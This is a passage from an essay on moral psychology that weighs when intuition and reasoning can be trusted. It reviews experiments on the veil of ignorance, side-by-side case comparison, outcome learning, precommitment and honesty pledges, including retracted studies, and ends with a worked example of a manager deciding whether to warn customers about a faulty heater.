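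Good data means experience with similar cases. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean will probably manage in the Mediterranean but may be useless at ice fishing in Manitoba. Greene thinks Footbridge is similarly far from our moral experience. In ordinary life, shoving someone into danger almost never saves anybody, and people's learned aversion to it doesn't disappear just because they are told that this shove will save five. He compares this to a well-fed rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

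Good training requires feedback that rewards the right things. A chess player who makes a bad move tends to lose, but people who misjudge others may never find out. If you blame your friend's flatmate without knowing that he had lost his job, you may never learn of your mistake, and your friend will probably thank you for your support. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. A child who grew up in a slave-owning family would have had plenty of experience and constant correction from adults, all of which trained her to accept slavery. Greene points out that a prosecutor who plays on a jury's racial prejudice may be just as skilled at reading people as Railton's lawyer.

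Greene therefore trusts intuition more on how to treat members of one's own group, such as whether to steal from a neighbour, than on disputes between groups. On issues like abortion or the death penalty, people on each side have learned their intuitions from others who share them, and when the two sides' intuitions contradict each other, at least one side must be wrong. Railton accepts that learning from biased experience produces biased intuitions, and Greene describes their disagreement as one of emphasis.

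### When to distrust reasoning

Reasoning has an advantage over intuition on new problems, because a person can work out the likely results of an act that nobody has tried before. But each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and a careful argument can still go wrong if it leaves out something important. Greene also warns that thinking for longer does not necessarily remove the influence of a bad intuition. If you weigh a prejudice against a good reason, you may end up with a compromise between them.

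It is also hard to tell whether an argument is the real source of a conclusion. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene describes shoppers who explained their choice between pairs of tights by the knit or the sheerness. The tights were identical, and people tended to choose those on the right. Greene suspects that deontological philosophers do something similar, building theories to justify what they already feel. He may be right about some of them, but a utilitarian who enjoys shocking people or wants to seem tough-minded could be rationalising too. The suspicion is strongest when the reasoner benefits from the conclusion, because motivated reasoning is then more likely.

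A terrible conclusion is also evidence against the argument that leads to it. Horne's participants had reason to doubt the principle about saving lives after reading Transplant. Rejecting their intuition about the patient just because it is an intuition would be as careless as rejecting every argument that makes you uncomfortable.

Philosophers usually handle such conflicts with a method John Rawls named reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, giving neither automatic priority. You might respond to Transplant by adding that nobody may use a person as a means to save others. But most people still approve of throwing the switch when the side track loops back, which makes the workman a means too. You would then have to revise the principle again or give up your judgement about the loop.

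Singer objects that a theory designed to fit unreliable intuitions will inherit their mistakes. Folke Tersman replies, as Berker notes, that people can include evidence about the reliability of their intuitions among the things they have to fit together. Greene recommends much the same and calls it "double-wide" reflective equilibrium. Using this method, you would give less weight to the feeling that pushing someone with a pole is worse than dropping them through a trapdoor, because you know what causes the feeling and can't defend it. You would also give less weight to an argument you had sought out because you wanted its conclusion.

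Two people who start with different convictions may each make their views consistent and still disagree. Alexander Stephens, the Confederate vice-president, made his principles fit his support for slavery by denying that all men are equal. If he had considered the wider evidence, he would have had to explain why people who shared his view so often profited from slavery, and why the people who were enslaved did not share it. He might have found explanations that satisfied him, since deciding how much such evidence counts also takes judgement.

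## Ways of deciding that have been tested

Someone who tries to make her principles and judgements fit together still has to choose which cases and people to think about. If she wants a particular answer, she will probably choose ones that support it. Some procedures limit this choice by fixing what she considers or when she considers it. Researchers have tested several, with mixed results, and two of the best known have failed.

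### Not knowing who you will be

Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. Even selfish people would then have no way to favour themselves. The procedure is meant to prevent partiality, the tendency to see whatever suits oneself or one's group as fair.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested veil-of-ignorance reasoning as a two-step exercise in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. In the Footbridge version, people first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people whose lives were at stake, and said what they would want the bystander to do, considering only their own interests. If the bystander pushed one person to save the other five, they would have a five-in-six chance of living. Otherwise, they would have a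 one-in-six chance. They then judged the ordinary Footbridge case, and approved of the push more often than people who had judged that case without doing the exercise first.

The seven experiments had 6,261 participants, and one measured a real donation. *Want to be fair?* (Brancaccio and Shin, 2020) describes that experiment, in which $200 could go to an Indian charity that would cure two people of blindness or to an American charity that would cure one. American participants who first imagined a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians were more likely to choose the Indian charity. This was real behavior, but choosing between two charities involves less temptation than a chance to keep the money.

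The exercise also makes people work with probabilities and imagine being someone else, and either could change their answers without making them more impartial. To check this, Huang and colleagues asked 735 people about a self-driving car that must either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. One group imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, which matches the real proportions, and the other a nine-in-ten chance. The first group was more likely to approve of a car that swerves. This comparison may slightly overstate the veil's effect, since imagining that you are probably the passenger could make you more protective of passengers.

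Nobody stands to gain from an answer to Footbridge, so it is a poor test of whether the veil reduces bias towards oneself. A later experiment, run in the United States during a peak of the COVID-19 pandemic, came closer to testing this. The 1,256 participants judged whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Either patient would live to 80 if saved, so the younger one would gain 55 years and the older one 15. Among people who had first imagined a 50% chance of being each patient, 61% found this acceptable, compared with 53% of those who had not.

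The change was largest among people aged 60 or over. Without the exercise, 33% of them accepted the doctor's choice, compared with 62% after it, which closed the gap between them and younger people. These percentages are rough because only 110 participants were that old. The ventilator decision was also hypothetical.

When people did not know which patient they would be, 77% wanted the younger one to have the ventilator, but only 61% then called that choice morally acceptable. Some people evidently knew what they would choose from behind this veil of ignorance and still thought it wrong. They may have had a good reason, because a fair person might care who arrived first, which makes no difference to a purely selfish person behind the veil.

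The result also depends on how people are supposed to choose when they don't know who they will be. If they go by the odds, they will nearly always want to save the most lives. According to *Cultural theory and political philosophy*, Rawls instead assumed that people who might end up in the worst position would want to make that position as good as possible. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) tested one version of the veil based on Rawls and another based on the economist John Harsanyi, who gave every position equal odds. The veil, which is meant to remove irrelevant influences, affected judgements about self-driving cars, but its effect seemed to depend on the order in which people received the information.

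The veil could entrench a mistake in at least two ways. Transplant involves the same odds as Footbridge, so a person who considered only the odds would approve of killing one patient for his organs, which nearly everyone rejects. She might decide that nearly everyone is wrong, when she has forgotten to ask what it would be like to need a hospital that does this. The veil also protects only the people somebody thought to include, so a slave-owner who imagined he could be any white citizen of his state might have concluded that slavery was fair.

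### Judging cases side by side

When Greene varied how the man falls from the footbridge, each participant read only one version. People who rejected pushing him with a pole therefore couldn't notice that they might have accepted dropping him through a trapdoor. Showing people both cases together is meant to expose this kind of inconsistency.

*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper, reports an online test in which 1,313 people used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent. Each person's inconsistency score was the sum of the gaps between their two answers in each pair, so it could range from 0 to 25. In the first round, people rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs.

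Everyone then judged the cases again. One group saw them separately as before, and another saw each pair together on one screen. A third group also saw the pairs together, but first they were shown their original answers and asked whether these were consistent.

| | Separately again | Side by side | Side by side with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
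| Average reduction in inconsistency | 23% | 38% | 48% |
| Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent | 38% | 52% | 51% |

Even people who saw the cases separately became more consistent. Random changes in their answers don't explain this, because such changes should break about as many matches as they create. Seeing the cases together increased consistency more, with an effect size of 0.27. The further gain from the prompt was not statistically significant (p = 0.069, n = 862), and the prompt did not raise the share of pairs that became fully consistent.

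People who admitted an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it. However, some admitted it and did not change their answers, while others corrected their answers without admitting it. Haidt would not expect people to revise their judgements so readily without encountering an opposing argument. But the study measured only judgements, and participants had nothing to lose by changing them.

This procedure has two risks. Someone has to decide that the cases are equivalent, and a person who treats them differently may have seen a difference the researchers missed. She can also make her answers match by changing the better one, as when someone who condemns a friend's lie but excuses her own becomes consistent by excusing both.

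### Learning from how decisions turn out

In the courtroom drama *Terror*, a fighter pilot shoots down a hijacked airliner with 164 people aboard to protect 70,000 in a stadium. His reasoning overlooks the possibility that the passengers were about to overpower the hijacker. Weighing consequences can go wrong when a person misses one. Following a rule can also go wrong if it doesn't suit the situation. People might learn which method to rely on from the results of their last few decisions.

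*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) describes four experiments with 2,328 people. Participants made 13 choices in realistic dilemmas where a moral rule favoured one option and a simple weighing of costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice, they read what happened. For half the participants, breaking the rule for the greater good always turned out well and following it always turned out badly. For the other half, the outcomes were reversed.

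In the first experiment, 52% of people in the group where cost-benefit reasoning succeeded chose the cost-benefit option in their first dilemma, and 68% chose it in their last. In the group where rules succeeded, the share choosing it fell from 56% to 44%. Afterwards, the first group also agreed more with general statements in favour of harming some people to help others (effect size 0.56).

The second experiment included a real decision about money. Participants divided £200 between a charity for conventional medical research and one that promotes trials in which healthy volunteers are deliberately infected to speed up vaccine research. The group that had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave an average of £97.70 to the second charity, and the other group gave £86.73. This difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), and only because the researchers had predicted its direction in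 advance.

Maier and colleagues think many participants learned about ways of deciding as well as about particular acts. In their model, a person keeps a running estimate of how often each way of deciding leads to a good result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts as if cost-benefit reasoning had produced one good result and one bad one, an estimate of 50%. If four of her next five attempts turn out well, she has five good results out of seven, and her estimate rises to about 71%. She will then be more willing to weigh costs and benefits, even in a very different kind of dilemma.

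In the second experiment, this model best described 79% of people in the group where cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, but only 19% in the group where rules succeeded. Most people in the rules group seem to have learned something simpler about whether to act or hold back, so the evidence that people learn to trust rules in general is weaker.

In these experiments, people's approach to moral dilemmas changed within a single session, without anyone arguing with them. The change wasn't necessarily an improvement, because the researchers decided how every choice would turn out. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* reports that people learned even arbitrary moral rules from feedback within 30 trials. Outside the laboratory, people may also draw the wrong lesson from good luck. For example, someone who drives home drunk ten times without an accident may conclude that drunk driving is safe.

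### Answering to other people

An excuse that satisfies you may not satisfy anyone else, so having to explain a decision should make weak excuses harder to use. But an employee who knows the boss's opinions may move towards them before explaining a decision, as people did before meeting their partners in the experiment Haidt cited. Explaining it to someone whose opinion you can't guess should be safer, since you can't prepare by agreeing with them. The experiment did not test this, however, and had nothing to do with moral conduct.

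Group discussion can make it harder to ignore the person who would be harmed, as it seemed to in the gambling study. But it doesn't always push people towards saving the most lives, and it pushed the Japanese students who judged the trolley case away from that choice.

Groups can also follow whoever speaks first, as some of the Riverside students may have done when they made their pledges. If everyone in a group has the same blind spot, discussion may make them more confident without exposing it. No enslaved person had a vote when Congress debated and passed the Corwin Amendment.

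### Deciding before the temptation arrives

Adopting a rule in advance, or precommitment, should help with motivated reasoning because people choose the rule before they know which answer they will want. If Uhlmann's students had settled on a principle before learning whether the man was called Chip or Tyrone, and then kept to it, his name could not have influenced their choice.

The direct evidence is much worse than it looked until recently. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published a famous study of how people work under deadlines, including ones they set themselves. In one experiment, 99 professionals had three short papers to write, and in another, 60 students had three proofreading tasks. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports that Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin repeated the proofreading experiment and published results in July 2026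 that did not support the original ones. Data Colada, a blog that examines suspicious research, then found evidence of tampering in the data from both of the original experiments.

The journal retracted the study in September 2026, at Wertenbroch's request. Ariely agreed that the data could not be trusted and said he was not sure how this had happened. He also advised people who believed in precommitting to deadlines to "believe it less". Even sound results about proofreading would have been little evidence about whether people keep moral rules when they have a reason to break them.

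A rule set in advance can also become an excuse. Suppose that, before either of you was tempted to leave the other with the whole rent, you and your flatmate agreed to give two weeks' notice. The rule is a bad one if your flatmate can't find a new tenant in two weeks, but following it can feel like integrity because you agreed to it beforehand.

### Moral reminders and signatures

People who have stopped noticing the ethical side of a decision might behave better if reminded of it. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that a simple reminder worked. They had 229 people write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. Everyone then had four minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10. Two people, chosen at random, would receive $10 for each grid they said they had solved.

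Some participants kept their worksheets and could exaggerate their scores without getting caught. In this group, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. Among participants who had to hand in their worksheets, the averages were 3.06 and 3.12, respectively. Listing the commandments seemed to have stopped the cheating entirely.

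*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) describes a repeat of the experiment in 25 laboratories. The main analysis covered 19 of these, with 4,674 people. Those who had a chance to cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after recalling the commandments than after recalling books, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. In the original experiment they claimed 1.45 fewer, and the new interval excludes any reduction close to that size. The original researchers had supplied their materials and approved the plan.

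Perhaps a reminder has to concern the decision itself to work. Listing the commandments may bring honesty to mind without making people ask whether the number they are about to write down is true. In Philippsen's punishment experiment, the instruction to think about a partner's fairness was more specific, and it had a small effect.

Signing a promise of honesty at the top of a form seems to meet that requirement, because the promise concerns the figures the person is about to report. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest when they signed a form before filling it in rather than after. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and data from 13,488 customers of a car insurance company. Governments began to use the idea.

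Eight years later, all five retested the claim with two other researchers. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) describe six new studies with 5,794 people, who could earn more by lying about dice, word puzzles or number grids. None of the studies found that signing first reduced cheating. The last repeated one of the original experiments with 1,235 people, more than ten times as many as before. In that study, 56% of those who signed at the end cheated, which left ample room for signing first to reduce cheating.

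Kristal and colleagues also posted the old insurance data online, where other researchers could examine it. Customers who signed at the top appeared to report driving about 2,400 miles more, which looked like greater honesty. Data Colada showed in 2021 that the figures could not be genuine. As many cars had been driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had been driven more than 50,000. Round numbers were common in customers' earlier mileage reports, but in the reports from the experiment they were no more common than other numbers, as one would expect from a random number generator.

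No one can tell from the data who fabricated them. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, and Data Colada's later post *Clusterfake* also raised concerns about one of the paper's laboratory experiments.

These failures concern where people sign, so they don't show whether a promise of honesty is better than no promise. Several laboratory studies have found that people cheat less after promising to be honest. In the first of the 2020 studies, however, people who signed before reporting their dice rolls claimed an average total of 14.76, and people who did not sign first claimed 14.48. Honest reports would have averaged 13. Promises could also do harm if an organisation collects signatures and stops checking the figures.

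### A manager with a faulty heater

Suppose Ruth manages a company that makes electric heaters. An engineer tells her that a thermostat sometimes overheats. The company has sold 20,000 of these heaters, to homes with 40,000 people in total. The engineer expects four people to suffer serious burns this winter if the company doesn't warn its customers, and none if it does. But after a warning, 40 of the company's 200 staff would probably lose their jobs, and Ruth would lose her bonus. The law leaves the decision to her.

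Ruth spends an evening thinking it over. She reasons that the engineer's estimate is uncertain, that her staff have families, and that some customers might go back to old gas fires, which could be more dangerous. All of this is true, and she decides to wait for further tests in the spring. She may have weighed these reasons fairly, but every one that came to mind favoured the choice that protects her bonus, and a second evening of thought might well produce more reasons for the same choice.

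She then tries the veil of ignorance, and imagines an equal chance of being any of the 40,200 customers and staff. The bonus that was on her mind all evening now matters to only one of them. If the company says nothing, she has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious burn. If it warns people, she has no chance of a burn but about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing her job. Going by the odds, she should want the warning if a serious burn is more than ten times as bad as losing a job. If she plays safe, as Rawls expected, she will want the warning anyway, because a burn is the worst possible outcome.

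This is a clearer way to think about the decision, but it relies on the engineer's figure. If Ruth has persuaded herself that only one person will be burned, a burn would have to be 40 times as bad as losing a job for speaking up to be justified, and she may keep quiet, believing she has been impartial. The calculation also ignores that customers never agreed to the risk and could avoid it by unplugging the heater.

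Next Ruth compares cases. Last year a supplier kept quiet for months about a fault in a machine that could have crushed a worker's hand, and she stopped buying from them. She writes the two cases side by side and looks for a difference that would excuse her. She had asked the supplier directly about safety, whereas no customer has asked her about the thermostat. That difference might matter, but customers can hardly ask about a fault they have never heard of. She decides to send the warning.

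Neither procedure would have helped if the engineer had called the fault a "tolerance issue" and Ruth had seen only a question about repair costs. The comparison also worked partly because of the case she happened to pick. She could have thought of a rival company that said nothing about a similar fault and had no fires, and concluded that silence was normal in her industry. It would be safer to have someone else choose the second case, preferably a colleague whose bonus doesn't depend on the heaters.
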